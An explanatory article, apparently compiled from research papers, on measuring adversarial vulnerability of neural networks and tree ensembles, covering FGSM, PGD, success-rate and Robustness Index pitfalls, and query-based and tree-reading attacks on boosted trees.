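# Measuring and comparing the adversarial vulnerability of neural networks, gradient-boosted trees and other model families

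## What is a gradient-sign attack, and which kinds of model are compared?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as images of handwriting into digits or card payments into fraudulent and legitimate. Machine-learning classifiers learn their rules from labelled examples, and a small, deliberate change to an input can make many of them give the wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice or care about. The gradient-sign attack, or fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is the simplest way to find an adversarial example and has been a common test of models since 2014. It only works on models that can be differentiated, which rules out several of the most popular classifiers, those built from decision trees. Comparing the vulnerability of different kinds of model therefore requires more than running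 this attack on all of them.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the usual definition, which comes from work on images. Take a classifier f and an input x whose true label is y. An adversarial example x′ meets two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for combining many small changes into one overall size. FGSM uses the max norm (L∞), which is the largest change to any one feature. A feature is one of the numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the amount of a payment. With ε = 0.1, the attacker may change every feature at once, each by up to 0.1 in either direction.

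The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, and they found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried.

FGSM is an evasion attack, meaning that it changes the input to a trained model without changing the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model is damaged during training.

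### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, an attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute anything the model's owner can, including gradients. Few real attackers have this much knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues think the setting is worth analysing because it shows how a system performs in the worst case.

Other attackers can only query the model, which means sending it inputs and reading its outputs. If the model returns a confidence score, they can estimate a gradient without seeing the parameters by changing a feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only a label, they have to search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. All of these are direct attacks, because the attacker computes them on the target model, the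 one whose errors are being measured.

An attacker may also have no access to the target model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who knows which features the target uses and can collect data similar to its training data, but cannot query it. The attacker trains a source model on the similar data, attacks that model with full knowledge of it, and tries the resulting inputs on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and its success depends on both the source and the target.

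Real attackers may use none of these methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

### The model families

Logistic regression is the simplest of the models. It multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get a score, z = w·x + b. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. Softmax regression handles more than two classes by computing a score like this for each one.

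A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of score, but training picks the weights that leave the widest margin between the classes. In a kernel support vector machine, the score depends on how similar the input is to certain training examples, and the boundary can curve.

Neural networks compute many weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. The networks in tabular studies are often small, typically with two hidden layers rather than the dozens in an image model.

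A decision tree is a branching series of threshold tests. One test might compare the amount of a payment with 500 euros, and the next the age of the account with 30 days. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a fixed answer. Single trees are easy to read but tend to be less accurate than groups of them, and there are two common ways to build a group. A random forest contains many trees, each trained separately on a random portion of the data, and averages their outputs or puts them to a vote. Gradient boosting trains small trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain after the trees before it, and adds their outputs together. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations. (The "gradient" in the name refers to how training works. It does not mean that the finished model has a useful gradient for an attacker.)

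Logistic regression, neural networks and support vector machines with the usual kernels are differentiable, apart from isolated kinks in some networks, so a tiny change in the input produces a proportionate change in the score. Trees are not differentiable, because their output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Summing or averaging many trees only produces more steps.

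A gradient attack on a tree model may leave the input unchanged. The results will then make the model look immune to attack, which can mislead anyone comparing model families. In *FraudBench*, a benchmark of attacks on financial models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) treat gradient-attack results for XGBoost as cases where no attack took place, and judge XGBoost's robustness mainly by attacks that use only queries.

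### Why tabular data makes the comparison matter

Comparing model families is more useful on tabular data, such as bank records and network logs, than on images, where neural networks dominate. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large comparison of methods for tabular data, describes gradient-boosted trees as a strong competitor since their invention more than two decades ago. Zeng and colleagues report that these trees are also a common production choice for fraud detection, and put worldwide losses from card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. In fraud detection, credit scoring and network intrusion detection, someone gains directly from a wrong answer, and the institution can realistically choose either a neural network or boosted trees.

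FGSM also suits tabular data poorly, whether or not the model uses trees. A pixel can take almost any value, but a table often stores a category as a series of zeros with a single one, which a gradient-sign step turns into meaningless fractions. There are also columns an attacker can't change. A borrower, for example, can misstate their income but can't edit a credit bureau's records. And a numerically small change may have a large effect on meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed, which alters one field and rightly changes the decision.

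*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool designed to address these problems. Four of its five attacks only need to query the model, so the tool works on trees. It gives less weight to altered records that break the rules of the data. The case study is a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions.

### Deriving the gradient-sign step

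Training a differentiable model means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y) on fixed data. The loss grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y for the input x. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

Call the change to the input δ, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. For small changes the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

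L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, with no δᵢ larger than ε in either direction. Because the cap applies to each feature separately, so does the solution. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, δᵢ = −ε. Put together, these choices give the attack:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

The approximate loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), the largest increase possible within the cap. The formula for x′ uses only the sign of each gᵢ, so a feature that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that dominates it. The attack is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation.

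Logistic regression makes a good example because the arithmetic fits on a page. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), there is no bias, and the input is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the model chooses the positive class, with a probability of about 67%. Let that be the correct answer. The loss rises when the score falls, so the attacker lowers the features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight:

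x′ = (0.4 − ε, 0.2 + ε, 0.2 − ε)

The score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, and any larger budget flips the answer. At ε = 0.25 the score is −0.175 and the probability of the correct class is down to about 46%. Direction matters a great deal here. Moving each feature by 0.25 gives eight combinations of up and down, and only the one that FGSM picks changes the answer. (It also takes the third feature to −0.05, which would be impossible if that feature were an amount of money.)

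For this model, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows, because the score is a linear function of the input. A neural network's score is only approximately linear, so one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient before each. After every step, it moves any feature that has gone more than ε from its original value back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD a standard test.

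### The original results

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM as part of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a softmax classifier with no hidden layers failed under an average distortion of 0.062, only slightly more than the 0.058 needed for a network with two hidden layers. This gave reason to doubt that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks was the cause, as many people believed at the time.

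Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models are too linear. In a weighted sum over n features, with weights of average size m, a gradient-sign step shifts the score by ε·m·n. Each feature changes only slightly, but the total shift grows with n. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a budget of ε = 0.25 shifts the score by 196 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On this view, deep networks behave much like linear models because their designers chose nearly linear components to make training easier.

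The error rates below are for direct FGSM attacks. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The units of an RBF network respond only to inputs close to a stored centre.

| Model | Task | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
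| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Before the attack, the logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of its digits. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read the altered digits without difficulty, even with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not help much either, since the group still misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits when the attack targeted all twelve.

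These figures show that a model does not need to be deep to be vulnerable, since the shallow linear models did worst. They are poor evidence that the maxout network is safer than softmax regression, because FGSM is only an approximate attack on a deep network, and a stronger attack might well have caused errors on the remaining tenth of the examples. The comparison did not include tree models.

There is evidence against the linear explanation, even though the attack works. The networks in question are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. If linearity were the cause, an input and its adversarial version should usually share a region. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.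 FGSM can still succeed if the gradient at the starting point leads to an input with a higher loss.

Researchers now use FGSM mostly as a quick first test and as a fast way to generate adversarial examples for training. For more reliable measurements, they use PGD or suites of several attacks, such as AutoAttack. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) ran FGSM on a small neural network that detects phishing sites, and accuracy fell from about 91% to 30% at ε = 0.3. Accuracy stayed near 72% under PGD, the stronger attack, but their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.1, a third of what FGSM used.

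## How is attack success counted, and when do the measures disagree?

Rajhans and Khawarey used FGSM to reduce their phishing detector's accuracy from about 91% to 30%, a result that can be reported as three different success rates. The detector misclassified 70% of the attacked inputs. The attack turned 61% of all inputs from right to wrong, which is 67% of the inputs the detector had originally classified correctly. All three figures are correct, and papers use "attack success rate" for more than one of them, so readers need to check what a figure measures before comparing it with another.

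### Two success rates

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success rate as the share of all test inputs that the model gets wrong after a change no larger than ε. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) counts only inputs that the model got right before the attack.

Suppose a fraud detector checks 100 payments and gets 12 of them wrong with no attacker present. That leaves 88 for an attack to break. The two rates then come out as follows:

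| Payments the attack breaks | Success over all 100 | Success over the 88 first right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% |
| 22 | 34% | 25% |
| 44 | 56% | 50% |
| 88 | 100% | 100% |

If the attack breaks a share s of the 88 correctly classified payments, the rate over all payments is 0.12 + 0.88s, and the gap between the two rates is 0.12(1 − s). The choice of rate therefore matters most when the attack is weak or the model is robust. This is a particular problem for decision trees, because the rate over all payments is 12% for a gradient attack even when the attack has not changed any input.

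A third version counts any change in the model's answer as a success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, that some papers use this version. With two classes, an attack that changes one of the 12 wrong answers counts as a success even though it makes the answer right.

### Robust accuracy and recall

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. If the attack breaks 44 of the 88 payments, robust accuracy is 44%, which is one minus the whole-set success rate. The restricted success rate also depends on clean accuracy, the accuracy without an attack. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the relation:

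success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

For the fraud detector this is 1 − 0.44/0.88, or 50%.

*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended models, uses success rate on the grounds that robust accuracy reflects a model's starting accuracy as much as its resistance to attack. That is a fair reason, but a success rate counted only over inputs the model first classified correctly can favor the worse model. Suppose model P has 95% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy, while model Q has 80% and 52%. The attack succeeds against 40% of P's correct answers and only 35% of Q's, so Q looks more robust. Yet P gives more correct answers both with and without the attack, so there seems to be little reason to deploy Q.

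Some researchers attack only inputs that were classified correctly to begin with, so any later error must come from the attack. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, attacked tree models only on records that both the target and the source model had classified correctly. This filter kept 85%, 69% and 91% of the test records in their three datasets, with the lowest share in the dataset of intensive-care patients. The discarded records were probably the harder ones, so the success rates describe how the models behave on the easier part of the data.

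Both success rates treat all errors alike, which rarely suits security work. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malware detector's owner may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The measure for this is recall, the share of the positive class (here, the frauds or malicious programs) that the model catches.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 payments are fraudulent, and that the detector catches 16 of them before the attack and 4 afterwards. Recall falls from 80% to 20%. If only the fraudsters attack, the detector still classifies the same 72 legitimate payments correctly, and accuracy is still 76%. The robust accuracy of 44% applies when honest customers also disguise their payments as fraud. For a network intrusion detector under FGSM at ε = 0.1, Rajhans and Khawarey report 73% accuracy and 68% recall, so almost a third of the malicious connections got through.

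### From one budget to a curve

All of these measures depend on the budget ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting results over a range of budgets instead of reporting one. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found that 12 of 22 papers from three leading conferences still gave results for a single budget.

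Risse and colleagues also measured how much this matters by using PGD to attack five networks with the same architecture, trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of test images each network got wrong. A budget of 1/255 is one step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
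| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training with a robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins in several norms at once | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four defences at the smallest budget and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use for this dataset, so a researcher could defend any of the three rankings. Testing a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second.

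The same thing happens among newer models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked image models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, at budgets other than the official one. Nearly every model changed position. On CIFAR-10, 17 models moved at least five places when the size of a change to an image was measured by its straight-line length (the L2 norm).

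A curve of success against budget also helps to check the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise confirming that success never falls as the budget grows and that it eventually reaches 100%, because with no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the input with a real example of another class. For images, a change of up to 0.5 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture plain grey, so if a model still beats guessing at that budget, the attack is faulty.

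### Minimal distances and the Robustness Index

A researcher can also measure the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each input, rather than fixing a budget and counting errors. The size of this change is called the minimal adversarial distance, and papers usually report its mean or median over the test set. Chen and colleagues compared tree models by their average distances. They let every attack run until it succeeded, so the success rate was 100% for every model.

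Distances and success rates hold the same information. Let dᵢ be the minimal distance of input i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model gets the input wrong from the start. Assume that an input stays broken once broken, so that a larger budget never rescues it. At budget ε, the model then gets wrong exactly those inputs whose distance is no greater than ε:

success over all inputs at ε = share of inputs with dᵢ ≤ ε

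robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with dᵢ > ε

Sorting all the distances therefore gives the whole curve. The median distance is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, and the mean distance is the area under the curve.

The Robustness Index (RI) uses part of that area. Rajhans and Khawarey introduced it under this name in February 2026, in their study of phishing and intrusion detectors. It is accuracy under attack averaged over all budgets from zero to a chosen maximum:

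RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) reports the area under the curve of robust accuracy against attack budget, estimated from ten evenly spaced budgets between 0 and 0.3. It calls this metric the Area Under the Robust Accuracy Curve. The name was new, but the paper notes that other researchers had already used the metric.

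The index has a simple form in terms of distances. At each budget below its distance, an input counts as one correct answer, and from then on it counts as none. Its area is therefore dᵢ if it breaks before ε_max, and ε_max if it survives the whole range. In both cases that is the smaller of the two numbers, so averaging over the inputs gives:

RI = mean of min(dᵢ, ε_max) / ε_max

In other words, the index is the mean distance with a cap on each input, expressed as a fraction of the cap.

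The derivation assumed that an input broken at one budget stays broken at larger ones. This is always true for an ideal attacker, who can still use a change of size 0.1 when the budget rises to 0.2. It may not be true for FGSM, because its single long step can jump over a region where the model errs. Keeping any smaller change that has already worked fixes this.

After adversarial training, Rajhans and Khawarey's intrusion detector had a clean accuracy of 0.73, but its index was 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. The index is the average of an accuracy curve that starts at 0.73, so it can exceed 0.73 only if accuracy rises under attack. Either the detector became more accurate when attacked, which suggests that the attack worked badly, or the figures contain a mistake.

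### How two models can swap places

The cap matters because it decides how much credit a model gets for its most robust inputs. Take two models and four test inputs. Model A has minimal distances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.30, while model B has 0.15 for all four. With ε_max = 0.3, no distance exceeds the cap, and the index is:

A: (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30)/4 ÷ 0.3 = 0.583

B: 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5

With ε_max = 0.2, A's two large distances count as only 0.20 each:

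A: (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.625

B: 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75

Neither model has changed, but the order has. The two indices are equal at ε_max = 0.25, with A ahead above that point and B ahead just below it. Other measures split in the same way:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 0.1 | 50% | 0% | B |
| Success rate at ε = 0.2 | 50% | 100% | A |
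| Mean minimal distance | 0.175 | 0.15 | A |
| Robustness Index, ε_max = 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.75 | B |
| Robustness Index, ε_max = 0.3 | 0.583 | 0.5 | A |

The second and fourth rows disagree even though both use 0.2. The success rate is measured only at the end of the range, where B has already failed completely, while the index also counts B's resistance up to 0.15.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a follow-up to their first study, warn that index values are comparable only at the same ε_max. Sharing an ε_max is necessary but not enough, because the index ranks A and B in opposite orders at 0.2 and 0.3. The index weights all budgets in its range equally, which in effect assumes that an attacker is as likely to have a budget of 0.01 as one of 0.29. Where attackers can realistically make changes of at most 0.1, B is the safer model, regardless of the index at 0.3.

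### A model that ignores its input

The index also depends on accuracy on unmodified inputs. Consider a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, tested on data with two equally common classes. It is right on half of the inputs, and each of those counts for the full ε_max because no change to the input can alter the answer. It is wrong on the other half, and each of those counts for zero. Its index is therefore 0.5 for any choice of ε_max.

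That score would be higher than those of some useful models. A classifier that gets 98% of its inputs right, each with a minimal distance of 0.1, has an index of only 0.98 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 at ε_max = 0.3. Because the index mixes accuracy with robustness, a model can score fairly well with very low accuracy. Cinà and colleagues object to the area under the curve because it depends on clean accuracy and so does not allow a fair comparison between models whose clean accuracies differ.

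The problem is worse for averages without a cap. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The defence can use the votes to prove that no change within a certain radius will alter the result. Researchers often average this radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, can reach any average given enough noisy copies. They also compare it, on balanced data with two classes, with a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544) and with 200 (0.913 against 0.909), but the lower one with 100 (0.750 against 0.756).

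One remedy is to divide the index by clean accuracy, though the resulting score ignores errors made without an attack. It is the average capped distance over inputs that the model first got right, again as a fraction of ε_max. In Rajhans and Khawarey's first study, the phishing detector had an index of 0.756 under PGD and a clean accuracy of 0.91, while the intrusion detector had an index of 0.733 and a clean accuracy of 0.74. Division gives 0.83 for the phishing detector and 0.99 for the intrusion detector, which reverses their order even though the intrusion detector misclassifies about a quarter of its inputs with no attacker present. The constant classifier gets the maximum score of 1.

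Comparing models only on inputs that all of them classify correctly means they all start at 100% accuracy, but it hides their ordinary errors and changes the test set whenever someone adds a model. Scionis and colleagues instead measure how far each model's curve lies below the best result that any model achieves at each budget. Their score needs no single reference budget, but it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Reporting recall for each class reveals a constant classifier, which scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other, but it requires two numbers instead of one. Publishing the whole curve together with clean accuracy, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, is probably the least risky choice.

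### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a damaging change exists, but an attack can also miss a damaging change that exists. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's true vulnerability, and measured robust accuracy and measured distances are upper bounds on the true values. Exact values are usually impractical to compute. *RobustBlack* notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method is efficient in every case.

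For some tree models, the distance to the nearest adversarial example can be calculated exactly, which shows how much an attack overestimates robustness. Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. An attack that searches by querying the model found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.168, but the exact average was 0.064, so the search made the model look more than twice as robust as it was. They then trained a second model to resist attacks, for which the search gave 0.406 and the exact method 0.315. This training made the trees 4.9 times as robust by the exact method, but only 2.4 times by the search. A weak attack can therefore distort the comparison between two models as well as their individual scores.

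Settings that seem minor can have a similar effect. In their follow-up study, Rajhans and Khawarey varied the step size of a ten-step PGD attack on a neural network that detects intrusions. The network's index fell from 0.776 with steps of 0.005 to 0.674 with steps of 0.1. FGSM gave 0.713, so PGD was the weaker attack with the smaller steps and the stronger with the larger ones. For one XGBoost model, the index was 0.98 under one attack and 0.36 under another. Results can also depend on the software used to run the attack. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best results of any attack in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

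Using several attacks tightens the lower bound on vulnerability if the results are combined input by input. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 inputs, and 20 of those are broken by both, the model is vulnerable on at least 60. Reporting only one attack's 40% would leave out a third of the known failures.

### Combining measures in one score

A weighted sum of several measures can count the same effect twice, because the measures overlap. Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the restricted success rate are linked by the formula given earlier, so any two of them determine the third. A score built from all three counts the damage done by the attack both as lower robust accuracy and as a higher success rate.

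The choice of weights can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose models P and Q are each scored by a weighted average of clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the share of correct answers that survive the attack. With equal weights, P gets 0.71 and Q gets 0.66. If survival has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, P gets 0.63 and Q gets 0.65, even though P is more accurate both with and without the attack.

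Adding clean accuracy to the Robustness Index has a similar flaw, since every input the model gets wrong before any attack already lowers the index. For transfer attacks, Itzhakev and colleagues report how often an attack fools the source model, how often those successes also fool the target, and how often the attack fools both. The third rate is the product of the first two (in one experiment, 98.9% × 13.9% gives about 13.7%), so adding all three also counts the same successes more than once.

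One weighted score does have a clear meaning. If attackers send a share w of the inputs, a model's expected accuracy is:

(1 − w) × clean accuracy + w × robust accuracy

Model P has 95% clean and 57% robust accuracy, while model R has 90% clean and 70% robust accuracy. P gives more correct answers as long as attackers supply less than about 28% of the inputs, and R does above that share. The weight in this score is an estimate of the attackers' share of inputs, so evidence can correct it. The score still treats all errors as equally costly, so a bank that loses more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm would have to weight the errors as well.

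## How can a model without a usable gradient be attacked?

A tree with a single test shows why FGSM fails. Suppose a fraud detector uses one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and gives a score of −1 (legitimate) if the feature is below 0.35 and +1 (fraud) otherwise. It catches a fraudulent payment with a value of 0.40.

From 0.35 up to 1 the score is always +1, so the gradient at 0.40 is zero. The loss depends on the input only through the score, which makes its gradient zero too, and FGSM leaves the payment as it was:

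x′ = 0.40 + ε·sign(0) = 0.40

A larger ε makes no difference because it multiplies zero, and the gradient is also zero at every step of PGD from the same input. Yet the fraudster only has to lower the feature by slightly more than 0.05 to get the payment through. The score jumps at exactly 0.35, where the answer changes, so it has no gradient there.

A tree ensemble has no usable gradient, however many trees it contains. An ensemble of 200 trees, each up to six tests deep, contains at most 12,600 tests, which divide the input space into boxes with a constant score in each. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere inside a box, even very close to its edge. Even so, in their 2019 study of robust trees, Chen and colleagues fooled boosted trees with imperceptible, noise-like changes to images.

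There are two ways to attack a tree directly. An attacker can send queries that fall on different sides of a threshold, or can read the thresholds from the model itself. (A transfer attack from a differentiable source model also avoids the problem.)

### ZOO: estimating the gradient

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates a gradient from the model's confidence scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed it for neural networks whose parameters the attacker cannot see. To estimate the slope for feature i, it makes two queries, one with the feature slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered:

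gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, eᵢ stands for a change to feature i alone, and h is the width of the probe, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.0001. ZOO picks features at random, estimates their slopes, uses the estimates to change those features, and repeats. The aim is to reduce both the size of the overall change and the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. The estimates can be rough, because an attack often needs only the sign of a slope. On neural networks, ZOO worked about as well as the white-box attack it is based on.

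For the one-test tree, the two queries are at 0.4001 and 0.3999. Both return +1, so the estimated slope is zero and ZOO gets no more information than FGSM does. With a wider probe of h = 0.1, the queries are at 0.5 and 0.3, the scores are +1 and −1, and the estimate is 2/0.2 = 10. The sign correctly indicates that lowering the feature lowers the score, but the size means little, because h = 0.2 would give 5. A probe that is too wide can also miss a narrow range of values where the answer changes, so no single width suits every tree.

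### Square Attack: random search on scores

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack on image models that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The attack begins by adding vertical stripes to the image, each ε brighter or darker at random. It then picks a square patch at a random position and sets all the patch's pixels to ε above or ε below their original values, choosing one direction for each colour channel. If this shrinks the model's lead for the correct class, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change. The patches get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search stops when the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

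With a budget of 0.1, the attack on the one-test tree can only try 0.30 and 0.50. Each guess is equally likely to be either value, and 0.30 flips the answer. One change rarely flips the answer of a large ensemble, but it may lower the total score by moving the input to a different leaf in a few trees. The attack then keeps that change and adds to it, which it could not do if the model returned only a label.

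Square Attack is weaker on trees because it changes features by the maximum allowed amount. This suits a linear model, where the most damaging change is always at the limit of the budget, but a tree can err only within a narrow range. Suppose a feature has the value 0.40, the budget is 0.10, and the tree errs only between 0.32 and 0.35. The attack would try 0.30 and 0.50 and miss the error, however many queries it made, even though 0.34 is within the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a form of random search converges, but the proof assumes a smooth function, which a tree is not. The attack also changes square patches of an image, and these have no natural equivalent in a table because the order of its columns is usually arbitrary.

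### HopSkipJump: labels only

Some models return an answer without a score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to find small changes even then, by starting from an input that the model already gets wrong and working back towards the original:

1. Find any misclassified input, for example by mixing the original with more and more noise.
2. Repeatedly halve the line between this input and the original to find a misclassified point very close to the boundary.
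3. Send many small random probes from that point. Average their directions, counting a probe as positive if the model misclassifies it and negative if it does not. The average points roughly away from the boundary, into the region where the model errs.
4. Take a step in that direction, halving its length until the new point is misclassified.
5. Return to step 2 with the new point.

Suppose the attack on the one-test tree starts at 0.10. The halving step queries 0.25 and 0.325, which the tree misclassifies, then 0.3625, which it classifies correctly, and then 0.34375, which it misclassifies. After four queries, the attacker knows the threshold is between 0.34375 and 0.3625.

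HopSkipJump also estimates a direction from small probes, but it probes next to a boundary, where points on either side get different labels. ZOO usually probes inside a box, where all the answers are the same. The robust-tree study by Chen and colleagues gives a related reason why label-only attacks can work on trees. A tree's output jumps, but the distance to the boundary usually varies smoothly with small changes in the attack's direction, so an attacker can minimise that distance instead.

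The theory behind HopSkipJump assumes a smooth function, but a tree ensemble's decision boundary is made of flat surfaces that meet at corners. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) gives an example with three small trees in which an attack of this kind gets stuck. A closer misclassified point exists, but reaching it along the boundary requires first moving further from the original input, and the attack accepts only moves that reduce that distance.

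### Reading the trees

An attacker who has the model can avoid this kind of guesswork. With one tree this is easy, because each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. The attacker can list the leaves that give a different prediction, calculate how far the features must move to enter each box, and choose the nearest one.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, proposed a quicker search that doesn't look for the smallest change. It starts at the leaf the input reaches, goes up one level and looks under the other branch for a leaf of another class. It keeps going up until it finds one, then changes the features to satisfy the tests on the way to that leaf. Leaves that are close in the tree may be far apart in feature values, however. Reaching a neighbouring leaf could mean changing a payment by 1,000 euros, while a leaf on the other side of the tree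 needs a change of one euro. Even so, the total change across all pixels averaged only 1.05% for handwritten digits, compared with about 11.5% for the paper's attacks on several other kinds of model.

This method does not extend easily to an ensemble, because changing a feature to reach a new leaf in one tree may also change the leaves reached in others. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so an ensemble of K trees with N leaves each has up to Nᴷ combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because their tests contradict each other.

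Zhang and colleagues search these combinations directly. Their attack starts from a misclassified input and records the leaf that input reaches in each tree. It considers combinations that differ in only one tree, discards those that are impossible or give the right answer, and moves to the remaining one closest to the original input. It repeats this until no move reduces the distance. Moving to a new leaf counts as one step however wide the box is, so the flat regions that defeat ZOO do not stop it. The search is fast because it only needs to check trees whose thresholds currently limit the distance. It can still stop too early, so they run it from 20 random starting points and keep the best result.

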